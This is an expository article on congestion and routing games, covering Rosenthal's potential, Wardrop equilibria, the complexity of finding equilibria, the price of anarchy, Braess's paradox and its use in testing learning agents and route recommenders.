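# Congestion games and lane-changing games as tests of multi-agent coordination and route recommendations

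## What a congestion game is and why it is used as a test

A congestion game is a game theory model in which many agents choose among shared resources, and each resource gets worse as more agents use it. Roads are the usual example, since a road slows down as more drivers use it. The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced the model in 1973 for road networks and factory production, and researchers now also apply it to machine scheduling, wireless networks and internet traffic. *Fighting for Routes* (2023), a study of competing route planners, calls the congestion game a "reference model" for analysing inefficient traffic in distributed AI.

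More recently, researchers have used the same games to test how artificial agents behave in groups. They have a population of learning programs or language models choose roads repeatedly, sometimes adding a toll, a message or a route recommendation. They then compare the resulting travel times with those that selfish agents should end up with and with the best that any assignment could achieve, both of which they can calculate beforehand.

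### Agents, resources and costs

Paccagnan and Gairing (2021), in *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation*, give the definition in its usual form. There is a finite set of agents and a finite set of resources. Each agent has a list of allowed choices, and each choice is a set of resources: for a driver, the road segments that make up one route from home to work. Each resource r has a cost function ℓ_r, which turns the load on r (the number of agents using it) into the cost that each of those agents pays. An agent's own cost is a sum:

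cost of agent i = sum of ℓ_r(load on r), over every resource r in i's choice

The total cost, also called the social cost, is the sum of all agents' costs. The cost of using a road depends only on how many agents are on it, and is the same for each of them. The same definition applies if the roads are replaced by the lanes of a motorway.

Suppose ten drivers each choose between two roads. The ring road takes 10 minutes however many drivers use it. The bridge takes as many minutes as it has drivers, so one driver crosses in 1 minute and ten drivers need 10 minutes each. If all ten take the bridge, their travel times total 100 minutes, and no driver can save time by switching alone, because the ring road also takes 10. This is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no agent can do better by changing its choice while the others keep theirs. The social optimum, the assignment with the lowest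 total travel time, puts five drivers on each road, for a total of 50 + 25 = 75 minutes.

Selfish drivers won't stay at the optimum. A driver who switches from the ring road to the bridge cuts their own trip from 10 minutes to 6, saving four minutes. The switch also lengthens the trips of the five drivers already on the bridge from 5 minutes to 6, which adds five minutes in total. Selfish drivers consider only their own time, so they keep switching until the bridge is no faster than the ring road. The price of anarchy is the total travel time at the worst equilibrium divided by the total at the optimum, here 100/75, or 4/3.

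### Atomic and nonatomic games

With ten drivers the game is atomic, meaning that there are finitely many agents and each one changes the load. The nonatomic version treats traffic as a continuous flow in which no single driver affects the load. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) defines it for one unit of traffic travelling from a start to a destination. A flow specifies how much of that unit takes each route, and it is an equilibrium if every route in use is at least as fast as every other route under the resulting traffic. Transport researchers call this a Wardrop or user equilibrium. In the nonatomic form of the bridge game, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, the ring road has a travel time of 1 and the bridge has a travel time of x, the share of traffic on it. At equilibrium all traffic takes the bridge,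 for a total travel time of 1, while an even split would reduce the total to 3/4.

The two versions differ in their equilibria. The ten-driver game has another kind of equilibrium, with nine drivers on the bridge and one on the ring road. The driver on the ring road has no reason to switch, because the bridge would also take 10 minutes with ten drivers on it. The total is 91 minutes instead of 100. In a nonatomic game, as Cheng and Jiang note, all equilibria have the same total travel time, so they can use "the" equilibrium as a benchmark for uncoordinated traffic. An experiment with twenty real agents is atomic, so the experimenter has to specify which equilibrium the agents are compared with.

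Rosenthal proved that his model always has at least one equilibrium in which each agent picks one option rather than randomizing. His proof uses a potential function, a single number that, when one agent switches options, changes by exactly as much as that agent's cost.

### How a learning agent plays

Many experiments study whether and how agents reach an equilibrium. They often use reinforcement learners, which are programs that try actions, receive a numerical reward after each one, and come to favour the actions that earned high rewards. The simplest kind in common use is the Q-learner, which keeps a running estimate Q(a) of the value of each action a. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) uses a version with only one state, meaning that the agent observes nothing before it chooses and relies only on its estimates. After it takes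 action a and gets reward r, it updates Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)) and leaves the estimates for the other actions unchanged. In a routing game the reward is usually the travel time with a minus sign. If an agent's estimate for the bridge is −12, for a 12-minute trip, and the trip takes 20 minutes, a learning rate α of 0.1 moves the estimate to −12.8. At α = 1 the estimate would simply equal the latest reward, and at α = 0 it would never change; in between, it takes roughly 1/α trips to catch up with a change in conditions. Usually the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks at random, since otherwise it might never find out that a road it abandoned has cleared. Versions with several states keep a separate set of estimates for each thing the agent can observe, such as a recommendation, and may add a term for expected future rewards. There are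 proofs that Q-learning converges on the best behaviour when a single agent learns in a fixed environment, but there is no such guarantee with many learners, because each agent's road conditions depend on what the others are still learning.

### Coordination mechanisms

Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Nanavati, in *Coordination Mechanisms*, introduced that term for a fairly narrow device. A designer may slow some links down, or let some users go before others, but has to fix the rules in advance and cannot pay anyone. Taken broadly, the term covers anything a planner adds to a game to move selfish agents towards the optimum:

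- A toll adds a charge to a resource. In the ten-driver game, a toll on the bridge that drivers value at five minutes leaves four or five of them there, for a total of 76 or 75 minutes of travel.
- Altered rewards do the same job for learning agents, whose designer can train them on something other than their own travel time.
- Information changes what agents believe about the roads, for instance by reporting yesterday's travel times.
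- A recommendation is a suggestion or signal to an individual agent, which remains free to ignore it.
- Central assignment takes the choice away altogether.

Paccagnan and Gairing prove that well-designed taxes, such as tolls, do as well in the worst case as the best efficient algorithm with full control over every agent. They also prove that no other computationally tractable intervention, including giving agents information, can do better. Advice therefore can't beat tolls on worst-case performance. For routing apps, which can't charge or compel drivers, the relevant question is how close advice can come.

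Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) raise the problem in a passage on self-driving cars in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind. They ask whether there are joint policies for drivers that improve on the usual uncoordinated equilibrium without making anyone worse off and, if so, whether "a navigation app" could bring this about while drivers still have an incentive to take part. *Fighting for Routes* later cited this as an open problem about apps enforcing socially desirable outcomes, which is stronger than the original wording, since the original app has to keep drivers willing to take part.

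The five-five split in the bridge game passes the first half of that test. Compared with all ten drivers taking the bridge, it makes five drivers faster and leaves the other five at the same 10 minutes. It fails the second half because each driver sent to the ring road could save four minutes by disobeying. A correlated equilibrium is a rule for sending recommendations that every agent has reason to obey, so "send five of them round the ring road" is not one.

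### What a test has to measure

The obvious way to evaluate a mechanism is to compare the total cost with and without it to the optimum. Christodoulou and colleagues insist on using the original optimum, computed before the designer slowed anything down, because otherwise a mechanism could score well by making the best case worse. They also define social cost as the cost of the worst-off player, whereas most work on routing uses the total, and a mechanism can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

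The cost without the mechanism should be estimated by observing the agents as well as from theory, because agents who are still learning may be far from equilibrium. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) defines a "Price of Learning" for this purpose as the expected total cost at a given moment of the learning process, divided by the optimum. If a mechanism gets Q-learners to the optimum only after ten thousand mornings of heavy congestion, the final figure leaves out those earlier delays.

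A congestion game can also show whether some groups fare worse than others. Michailidis and colleagues compare the average costs of groups that start from different places. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports a similar gap between people and language-model agents using the same two roads. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. The overall average of about 71 minutes does not show this difference.

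For route recommendations, it also matters how much time an agent loses by obeying. Cheng and Jiang base their analysis on this loss. They call a flow an ε-approximate equilibrium if every driver's route takes at most 1 + ε times as long as the fastest one available, and ask how far total travel time can fall if drivers accept such routes. (This ε is unrelated to the Q-learner's exploration rate.) A recommender whose users travel 1% longer than they would on their fastest routes is very different from one whose users travel 40% longer, even if both reach the same total travel time.

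### Why researchers use these games

Researchers use congestion games as tests mainly because they can calculate the benchmarks, which are the equilibrium and the optimum. With two roads, this takes a few lines of algebra. On larger networks, the difficulty depends on the drivers' starts and destinations and on the road costs, as Meyers and Schulz (2008) show in *The Complexity of Welfare Maximization in Congestion Games*. If all drivers share a start and a destination, and each extra driver adds at least as much to a road's total cost as the one before, a fast algorithm finds the optimum. *Totally Unimodular Congestion Games* (Del Pia, Ferris and Michini, 2015) gives a single method for finding both an equilibrium and the optimum under similar conditions. Without the condition on costs, an equilibrium is still easy to find, but finding the optimum becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm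 handles every case in reasonable time. With different starts and destinations, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within any fixed multiple of the optimum unless P = NP.

The strongest negative results matter less for traffic research than they appear to, because their proofs rest on networks where it is hard to tell whether the optimal cost is zero, and travel on real roads always takes some time. For the cost functions that traffic engineers commonly use, Paccagnan and Gairing show that efficient methods come close to the optimum. Still, the optimum can be computed for the small networks in most experiments, but not for congestion games in general.

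Researchers can also set how much individual and group interests conflict. In the game of Ezaki and colleagues, two identical roads each take 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of commuters on them. An even split gives everyone 60 minutes and is both the equilibrium and the optimum, so there is no conflict, and agents who do badly have failed only to spread out. If 50 agents chose by independent coin flips, they would average 60.8 minutes, close to the optimum. Pigou's roads add a conflict, and *Resource Augmentation* (2020) varies its size by making the travel time on the congestible road x^d instead of x. Selfish drivers all take that road, so their total travel time is 1 whatever d is. The optimum falls from 0.75 at d = 1 to about 0.47 at d = 4, and towards zero as d grows, because when d is large, diverting a small share of the traffic makes the congestible road much faster.

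Adding agents doesn't require new rules. When travel time depends on the share of agents on a road, the same formula works for 20 agents or 50. Each agent does have less effect in a larger group. In that two-road game, one agent who switches adds 4 minutes to the new road's travel time in a group of 20 and 1.6 minutes in a group of 50, so the larger game is closer to the nonatomic theory.

An experimenter can check a new kind of artificial agent against human groups, which are noisier than the theory, as well as against the theory itself. Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, had groups of 18 subjects choose repeatedly between a main road and a side road of smaller capacity. The working-paper version, *Experiments and Simulations on Day-to-Day Route Choice-Behaviour*, by Selten, Schreckenberg and colleagues, puts the equilibrium at 12 drivers on the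 main road and 6 on the side road, and reports two treatments of six sessions each. Average numbers were close to the equilibrium, but fluctuations around it lasted until the end of the sessions. *Investigating and modeling day-to-day route choices based on laboratory experiments. Part II* (2023) draws on 312 participants in 17 groups, who chose between two or three routes for 75 to 110 rounds.

### What the games leave out

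Michailidis and colleagues object that the standard model assumes identical, rational and fully informed commuters, whereas real ones learn by trial and error and at different speeds. They cite evidence that people in low-income neighbourhoods explore less in their daily movements, which would make them slower to benefit from a new road. The model can accommodate such differences, and their study does so by giving groups different learning rates, but results for identical agents don't necessarily hold when agents differ.

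Agents also choose their routes simultaneously, and even when the game is repeated, they cannot react to traffic partway through a trip. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) points out that some congestion comes from the way vehicles follow one another, as in phantom jams, where drivers brake with a delay behind the car in front. A route-choice game leaves out these interactions. This is a tolerable simplification for choosing roads but a serious one for choosing lanes, since changing lanes means finding a gap next to another moving vehicle.

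The number of agents is normally fixed too, which can mislead about tolls in particular. According to the reviews that Carissimo and colleagues discuss, real road pricing works mostly by reducing the number of trips, with public transport as the alternative, and less by moving drivers to better routes. In a game where all ten drivers must travel, tolls cannot reduce the number of trips, so the game leaves out their main effect.

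Finally, players in the game care only about travel time. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020), a simulation study of drivers who use traffic information, warns against treating the results of earlier laboratory experiments on route choice as facts about traffic. Subjects in those experiments had minimising travel time as their sole objective by design, while data from real roads indicate that it isn't necessarily drivers' main one. Cheng and Jiang add that drivers may treat small differences in time as no difference, or stick with a familiar road that is slightly slower. This helps a recommender, because a driver who doesn't mind losing a minute is easier to redirect than the perfectly selfish one in the model. A scheme that fails in the game might therefore still work on a road.

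## How selfish choices reach an equilibrium

Agents who each pursue their own interest don't always settle into stable choices. Suppose two friends each choose between two roads, and one wants to take the same road as the other, who wants a different road. Whichever roads they choose, one of them would rather switch, so no pair of choices is stable. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may randomize, and in this game both friends must choose a road at random with equal odds each morning. An equilibrium is pure if each agent picks one option outright, and mixed if some agents randomize. *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria* (Rosenthal, 1973) uses a potential function to prove that congestion games always have a pure equilibrium.

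### Rosenthal's potential

The potential attaches one number to each outcome. For a road r, add up the travel times it would have with one driver, with two drivers, and so on up to its current load. Then add these sums over all the roads:

Φ = sum of [ℓ_r(1) + ℓ_r(2) + … + ℓ_r(load on r)], over every resource r

An empty road adds nothing to Φ. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, rearrange the sum to make it easier to picture. If the drivers join their roads one at a time, and each records the travel time at the moment of joining, ignoring everyone who joins later, then Φ is the total of the recorded times. This total is the same whatever order the drivers join in.

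When one driver switches from road r, which has load k, to road q, which has load m, the sum for r loses its last term, ℓ_r(k), which is the driver's travel time before the switch. The sum for q gains the term ℓ_q(m + 1), which is the driver's travel time after it. Nothing else in Φ changes, so Φ changes by exactly as much as the driver's own travel time. The same holds for routes made of several roads. Roads on both the old and new routes keep their load, the sum for each road only on the old route loses one term, and the sum for each road only on the new route gains one.

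If drivers switch only to save time, Φ falls with every switch, so no outcome can recur. There are finitely many outcomes, so the switching has to stop. It can stop only where no driver can save time by switching alone, which is a pure equilibrium. The drivers don't have to move in any particular order or choose the best switch available.

Take three drivers and two roads, where road A takes 2k minutes and road B takes k + 3 minutes at load k. These are all the possible loads:

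| Drivers on A and B | Time on A | Time on B | Φ | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 6 | – | 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 | 18 |
| 2 and 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | 12 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 + 4 + 5 = 11 | 12 |
| 0 and 3 | – | 6 | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 | 18 |

With everyone on A, each driver takes 6 minutes. If one driver moves to B, that driver takes 4 minutes, saving 2, and Φ falls by the same amount, from 12 to 10. After that, nobody gains by moving, because each driver now takes 4 minutes, while a second driver switching to B would take 5 and the driver on B would take 6 by returning to A.

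Fabrikant and colleagues give an example on a small network, where each driver's route from S to T goes through only X, only Y, or X and then Y. With one driver on each route, the driver going through only Y takes 9 minutes and can save a minute by switching to the route through only X. That switch reduces traffic on the road from Y to T, and the driver going through both points can now cut a 7-minute trip to 5 minutes by going through only Y. Φ falls from 18 to 17 and then to 15, after which all three drivers keep their routes.

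The potential Φ explains why selfish drivers stop switching routes, but not whether they stop at a good outcome, because Φ can fall while total travel time rises. In the ten-driver bridge game of the previous section, Φ is 65 at the optimum, where total travel time is 75 minutes. As selfish drivers leave the ring road for the bridge, Φ falls to 55 and total travel time rises to 91 or 100 minutes. Fabrikant and colleagues remark that Φ has no intuitive meaning as a measure of welfare.

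### Which games have a potential

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1996 that, conversely, any game with an exact potential like Rosenthal's is equivalent to a congestion game, because its choices can be relabeled as sets of resources in a way that reproduces all the costs. In any such game, an agent's cost is the sum of the potential, which is the same for every agent, and a term that depends only on what the other agents do. An agent can influence only the potential, so selfish agents in a congestion game act as if they were all trying to lower it.

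The chasing friends have no potential of any kind, since they could go on making improving moves forever. Other games lack an exact potential but have a looser one, which must fall whenever an agent gains, but can fall by any amount. In an example from Fabrikant and colleagues, people choose between two parties and want to be with their friends and away from their enemies. Improving moves end in that game too, provided friendship and enmity are mutual.

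Small changes to a traffic model can destroy the potential. According to *Representation of finite games as network congestion games*, a finite game can be represented as an ordinary network congestion game if and only if it has an exact potential. But if drivers differ in how much they add to the load, or in how a given load affects them, network congestion games can represent every finite game, including the one with the chasing friends. *On the Complexity of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Congestion and Local-Effect Games* studies players who control different amounts of traffic, such as a delivery company and a single commuter. These games may have no pure equilibrium, and deciding whether a given network has one is NP-hard.

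When some vehicles slow a road more than others, as lorries do compared with cars, an equilibrium may not exist on general networks. One does exist on parallel roads if each driver picks a single road, everyone on a road takes equally long, and every extra vehicle slows its road at least a little. When a driver switches roads and shortens their trip, both roads involved are then faster than the one the driver left was before the switch. If the roads' travel times are listed from longest to shortest, each such switch therefore moves the list down in dictionary order. Fabrikant and colleagues use this argument to show that improving switches eventually end.

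### Continuous traffic

Two decades before Rosenthal, the British researcher John Glen Wardrop proposed an equilibrium condition for road traffic. His 1952 paper, *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, asked how to predict the way traffic would spread over a road system after an improvement. The usual method was to assume a speed for the new road and send every vehicle by the quickest route, but speeds depend on traffic, so the rerouting would change the speeds used to choose the routes. Under Wardrop's condition, now named after him, all the routes in use take equally long. He thought it quite likely that traffic would settle into this state in practice.

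He could compute the answer for parallel routes by picking a travel time, working out how much traffic each route carries when it takes that long, and adjusting the travel time until the flows add up to the actual traffic. He thought the problem became very complicated for a whole network.

A general method came from Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955), in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, a report for the RAND Corporation that later became a book. Correa and Stier-Moses (2010), in *Wardrop Equilibria*, describe the idea: among all the ways of sending the traffic through the network, find the one that minimises

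B = sum of ∫ ℓ_r(z) dz from 0 to f_r, over every road r

where f_r is the flow on road r. This is Rosenthal's potential for continuous traffic, with the area under the cost curve in place of the sum ℓ_r(1) + … + ℓ_r(load). Moving a tiny amount of traffic from route P to route Q changes B by that amount times the difference between Q's travel time and P's. At the minimum no such move can lower B, so no route in use is slower than any alternative, and that is Wardrop's condition.

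Suppose three units of continuous traffic use roads A and B from the table, with flows a and b. Wardrop's condition requires 2a = (3 − a) + 3, so a = 2 and both roads take 4 minutes. Beckmann's integral is a² for road A and b²/2 + 3b for road B, and their sum reaches its minimum, 7.5, at the same flows.

The integral works because a road's travel time depends only on its own traffic. On a two-way street or at a junction, traffic on one road can also slow traffic on another. Correa and Stier-Moses explain that a version of the integral still works if the two roads affect each other equally. If the effects are unequal, there is generally no such minimisation problem, and researchers need other methods to prove that an equilibrium exists and to compute it.

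### How many equilibria there are

If no road gets faster as traffic increases, B is convex. It is shaped like a bowl, perhaps with a flat bottom, and has no separate dips where traffic could get stuck, so every equilibrium lies at the bottom. Correa and Stier-Moses explain that each road therefore has the same travel time in every equilibrium, so all equilibria have the same total travel time. The flows can still differ. If two roads both take 10 minutes at any load, every split of traffic between them is an equilibrium.

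If travel times strictly increase with traffic, the flow on each road is also unique, but the flow on each route may not be. For example, a trip might have two stages, each with a left and a right road that each carry half the traffic. The roads carry the same traffic whether all drivers stay on the same side in the second stage or all switch sides. *Network Models of Route Choice*, an article from Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, treats this as the normal case. Practical networks can have about ten thousand links and a billion routes in use, so many different route flows produce the same traffic on the roads.

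Atomic games lack this uniqueness, and their equilibria can differ by more than the two in the bridge game. Suppose Ana lives next to the north bridge and Ben next to the south bridge, and both drive into the same town. Crossing a bridge takes 10 minutes times the number of drivers on it, and reaching the farther bridge adds 5 minutes. Each trip takes 10 minutes if both drivers use their nearer bridge, and 15 if both use their farther one. Both outcomes, with total travel times of 20 and 30 minutes, are equilibria, because a driver who switched alone would share a bridge and take at least 20 minutes.

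The bad equilibrium persists because a driver who switches makes the new road slower. If Ana and Ben were each a continuous stream of traffic, a single driver could switch to the nearer bridge without slowing it, taking 10 minutes instead of 15. Replacing each of them with just three drivers who each add a third as much load would also break the equilibrium, because a driver who switched would take 13⅓ minutes instead of 15. Correa and Stier-Moses cite a proof that equilibria with finitely many players approach the Wardrop equilibrium as the number of players grows.

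In an experiment with a few agents who start in different places, apparent success or failure at coordinating may therefore simply be a different equilibrium.

### When everyone moves at once

Rosenthal's argument applies to drivers who switch one at a time. Suppose all three drivers from the table are back on road A. Each calculates that B would take 4 minutes instead of 6. If they all switch the next morning, B takes 6 minutes and Φ rises from 12 to 15. Each driver then expects A to take 2 minutes, so they all switch back. They can repeat this forever, driving 6 minutes every day, even though each switch would have shortened the driver's trip if the others had stayed put.

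Drivers can solve this problem by switching only some of the time. If each driver who could gain switches with probability one third, then from the all-on-A outcome there is a 4/9 chance that exactly one moves, which produces an equilibrium. Otherwise, the drivers try again the next day. Once they reach equilibrium, no driver has a reason to switch. Traffic modeled as a continuous flow also reaches equilibrium from any starting point, under a broad range of adjustment rules, when drivers reroute gradually.

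Algorithms that compute equilibria would also overshoot if they sent all the traffic down the currently fastest routes, so they shift only part of it at each step. The Frank–Wolfe method, which Correa and Stier-Moses say most commercial traffic software uses, shifts the share that lowers Beckmann's integral the most. It still tends to zigzag around the equilibrium.

The drivers in Rosenthal's argument also know how long another road would take if they switched to it. Q-learners have to find this out by trial and error, and they may never settle into an equilibrium.

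### Why finding an equilibrium can be hard

Even if drivers take turns changing routes, they may need a very long time to reach an equilibrium. An algorithm can find one quickly, however, when all drivers share a start and a destination. Fabrikant and colleagues replace each road with as many parallel lanes as there are drivers. Each lane holds one driver, and the lanes cost ℓ_r(1), ℓ_r(2) and so on. The lowest-cost way to route everyone through this new network minimises Φ, and standard algorithms find it quickly. In the three-driver example, road A becomes lanes costing 2, 4 and 6, and road B becomes lanes costing 4, 5 and 6. The three lowest-cost lanes cost 2, 4 and 4, which puts two drivers on A and one on B. This is the equilibrium, with a potential of 10.

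Fabrikant and colleagues prove that when agents have different starts and destinations, finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete, which means as hard as finding any object whose existence follows from a potential argument. Computer scientists know of no fast algorithm for such problems. The simplest version of the proof applies to resources in general and turns a logic puzzle into a game. In the puzzle, each variable is true or false, and there is a penalty w whenever three particular variables all have the same value. Each variable becomes an agent who chooses "true" or "false". Each trio becomes two resources, one for its agents who choose "true" and one for those who choose "false". A resource has zero delay with up to two users and a delay of w with three. Φ then equals the total penalty, so an equilibrium is a solution that no single change can improve, and earlier work had shown that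 these are hard to find. The proof for road networks needs a much longer construction.

Fabrikant and colleagues also show that some games have starting points from which every sequence of improving moves is exponentially long, whatever order the players move in. *Complexity of pure nash equilibria in player-specific network congestion games* (2008) proves that finding an equilibrium remains PLS-complete even with only three players if each can use only certain roads, although it becomes easy when the network has a fixed size.

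These are worst cases, and they require travel times that vary enormously, so that Φ can fall by tiny amounts over a very large number of moves. If 20 drivers use 10 roads and travel times are whole minutes up to 60, Φ is at most 10 × 20 × 60 = 12,000. Every improving move lowers Φ by at least 1, so there can be at most 12,000 such moves. For experiments on this scale, computational hardness is a poor explanation for why agents miss the equilibrium.

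Letting players randomize probably doesn't make an equilibrium easy to find, even though every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one and a search that accepts either kind has more targets. *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2020) proves that, in games with abstract resources, finding any equilibrium, pure or mixed, is as hard as any problem that belongs to both PLS and PPAD, the class that contains the search for equilibria in games generally. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) extends the result to road networks in which each road's travel time is proportional to its load.

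Babichenko and Rubinstein ask how selfish agents could reach an equilibrium that even a specially designed algorithm cannot find. They see this difficulty as a reason to study outcomes that are easier to compute, such as the correlated equilibrium. The difficulty matters less for continuous traffic, where minimising Beckmann's integral is a manageable computation, and their result concerns equilibria computed to extreme precision.

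## How much selfish routing wastes

At equilibrium, every driver is on the fastest route available, but drivers as a group can still spend much more time travelling than necessary. Researchers have worked out how large this waste can get in theory and have tried to measure it in cities and in the laboratory.

### Pigou's two roads

In Pigou's example, where the ring road takes one hour and the bridge takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, everyone takes the bridge at equilibrium and the average trip lasts an hour. If a planner could set x, the average trip in hours would be

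x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x²

The average travel time is lowest at x = 1/2, where it is 3/4 of an hour. Drivers on the bridge then need 30 minutes, and those on the ring road still need an hour.

As in the ten-driver game, time is wasted because drivers ignore the delay they cause others. One more driver on the bridge spends x hours crossing it and slows everyone already there, adding x hours in total to their trips. The driver's choice therefore adds 2x hours of travel time, which economists call its marginal cost. A planner adds drivers to the bridge until 2x equals the ring road's one hour, but selfish drivers keep coming until x equals one hour. A toll equal to the ignored delay would lead selfish drivers to split between the roads as the planner would.

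Congestion alone doesn't cause waste. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) note in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that the equilibrium is optimal on any network where every road's travel time is proportional to its load. The marginal cost of each road is then exactly twice its travel time, so the routes that look best to a selfish driver also look best to a planner. Waste therefore requires at least one road whose travel time isn't proportional to its load, such as the ring road, which takes an hour even when empty.

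### The Braess network

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess described a network in which a new road makes every driver's trip longer. Drivers travel from an origin O to a destination D through either junction A or junction B. The roads O–A and B–D each take x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use them, and the roads A–D and O–B always take one hour. Without the new road, half the drivers take each route at equilibrium, and every trip lasts 1/2 + 1 = 1.5 hours, which is also the lowest possible average.

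Now a free link opens from A to B, so that drivers can cross from one route to the other and avoid both of the one-hour roads. Let a be the share of drivers on O–A and b the share on B–D. The three routes then take:

- a + 1 hours through A only
- 1 + b hours through B only
- a + b hours through A and then B

Neither share can exceed 1, so crossing never takes longer than an outer route. At equilibrium everyone crosses, a and b both equal 1, and every trip takes 2 hours. A driver who switches back to an outer route also takes 2 hours.

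In Pigou's example, half the drivers do as well at equilibrium as at the optimum, but on the Braess network everyone loses half an hour. If a share c of the drivers cross the link and the rest split evenly between the outer routes, the average trip takes 3/2 + c²/2 hours, so even a planner would leave the link unused. The first drivers to cross gain a lot and do little harm. A driver who crosses when nobody else does takes one hour instead of 1.5, and if a tenth of the drivers cross, the average trip lengthens by only 18 seconds.

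With finitely many drivers, everyone crossing is not the only equilibrium. A driver alone on an outer route gains nothing by crossing, because the congestible road they would join would then carry every driver and take the full hour. Any outcome with at most one driver on each outer route is therefore an equilibrium. The shortest average trip at such an equilibrium is 1.625 hours with four drivers, not far above the optimum of 1.5, and 1.905 hours with 20 drivers.

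### The 4/3 bound

Both examples have a price of anarchy of 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos prove that this is the maximum for continuous traffic if each road's travel time is a linear function ax + b of its load x, with a and b nonnegative. This bound holds for networks of any size, with any number of origins and destinations.

The proof starts with half the traffic. A road with load x has a total travel time of ax² + bx, so its marginal cost is 2ax + b. If the road's equilibrium load is f, halving that load makes the marginal cost 2a(f/2) + b = af + b, which is the road's travel time at the full equilibrium. Selfish drivers use only the routes with the lowest travel times, so the halved traffic uses only the routes with the lowest marginal costs. Halving the equilibrium load on every road is therefore the best way to route half the traffic.

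A planner who wants to route all the traffic can start from there and add the other half:

1. The first half has a total travel time of af²/4 + bf/2 on each road. This is at least a quarter of the equilibrium total, af² + bf.
2. Marginal costs don't fall as traffic grows, so each driver in the second half adds at least as much time as a full equilibrium trip. Together these drivers add at least half of the equilibrium total.

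The optimum is therefore at least 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 of the equilibrium total. Roughgarden and Tardos show that the planner can't get below this bound by rerouting the first half of the drivers while adding the second. In Pigou's example the two halves contribute exactly 1/4 and 1/2, because the first half take the bridge for 30 minutes each and the second half add an hour each.

The same bound applies to a mechanical version of the Braess network, in which strings and springs hold up a weight. Cutting one taut string makes the weight rise, just as closing the link speeds up traffic. According to Roughgarden and Tardos, no combination of cuts can shorten the distance from the support to the weight by more than a quarter.

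### Finite groups and steeper curves

Finitely many agents can do worse than 4/3, because they can get stuck in a bad equilibrium. With linear costs the worst possible ratio is 5/2, and three drivers are enough to reach it. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each have their own street and bridge, and crossing a street or bridge takes as many minutes as it has drivers. Each can use their own street and bridge, or take a detour over the next person's street and both of the other people's bridges. If nobody takes the detour, each trip lasts 2 minutes. If everyone does, each street carries one driver and each bridge two, so each trip lasts 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 minutes. A driver who alone switches back to their own route shares the street with one other driver and the bridge with two, which also takes 5 minutes. Nobody gains by switching, so the detours are an equilibrium, with a total of 15 minutes instead of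 6.

The price of anarchy is based on the worst equilibrium, but agents may end up in a better one. *Routing Games in the Wild* (2017), a study of commuting in Singapore, cites research that weights each equilibrium by how many starting points lead to it. The weighted average is typically much closer to the optimum than the price of anarchy suggests.

Linear costs are also too gentle for real roads, where delays grow slowly at first and then sharply. Traffic engineers often use curves in which travel time rises with the fourth power of the load. For continuous traffic and costs of the form ax^p + b, Roughgarden and Tardos give the worst possible ratio as

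1 / (1 − p · (p + 1)^(−(p + 1)/p))

The bound is 4/3 for p = 1, about 1.63 for p = 2 and about 2.15 for p = 4. Pigou's two-road example again reaches it. If the bridge takes x⁴ hours, a planner who sends a third of the drivers round the ring road cuts the time on the bridge from 60 minutes to 12, and the average trip from 60 minutes to 28. *Routing Games in the Wild* estimates that, in Singapore, the difference between ratios of 4/3 and 2.151 is about 730,000 working hours a day.

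As p grows, the ratio grows without limit, so no bound on the price of anarchy holds for all increasing travel times.

### Selfish drivers and twice the traffic

Roughgarden and Tardos prove that the total travel time at equilibrium is at most the optimal total for twice as much traffic on the same roads. This holds for continuous traffic whenever travel times are continuous and never fall as traffic grows. The price of anarchy can still be far above 2. In Pigou's example with a very large p, the equilibrium total is 1 and the optimal total is close to 0. But if the traffic doubles, even a planner has to send about half of it round the ring road, so the optimal total rises to about 1.

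We can prove the theorem by supposing that no road's travel time can fall below its equilibrium level. Every route then takes at least as long as an equilibrium trip, so twice the traffic needs at least twice the equilibrium total travel time. This minimum adds at most the equilibrium total, because on each road it adds no more than that road's total travel time at equilibrium. Without the minimum, twice the traffic therefore still needs at least the equilibrium total.

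A planner with complete control over all the traffic therefore can't get the total travel time below what selfish drivers would produce with half the traffic. In a congested city, removing half the cars would save at least as much travel time as perfect coordination, although half the trips would be lost. The guarantee doesn't hold for finitely many agents who must each keep to one route, but a version of it holds if no agent controls much of the traffic and the travel-time curves aren't too steep.

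### Estimates for cities

In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007) computed the ratio of total travel time at equilibrium to the optimal total on the main roads of Boston, London and New York. They took the road layouts from Google Maps and used a very steep travel-time curve (p = 10), for which the theoretical maximum ratio is about 3.5. The ratios they found were much lower, peaking in Boston at 1.30, for 10,000 vehicles an hour travelling from Harvard Square to Boston Common. The ratio reached 1.24 on a route in London and 1.28 on one in New York.

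The Boston figure means that drivers spend 30% more time traveling than they would under the best routing, so the best routing would save 0.30/1.30, or 23%, of the time they now spend. Youn and colleagues describe it less exactly, as drivers wasting 30% of their travel time. A route recommender could save no more than 23%, even if every driver followed it.

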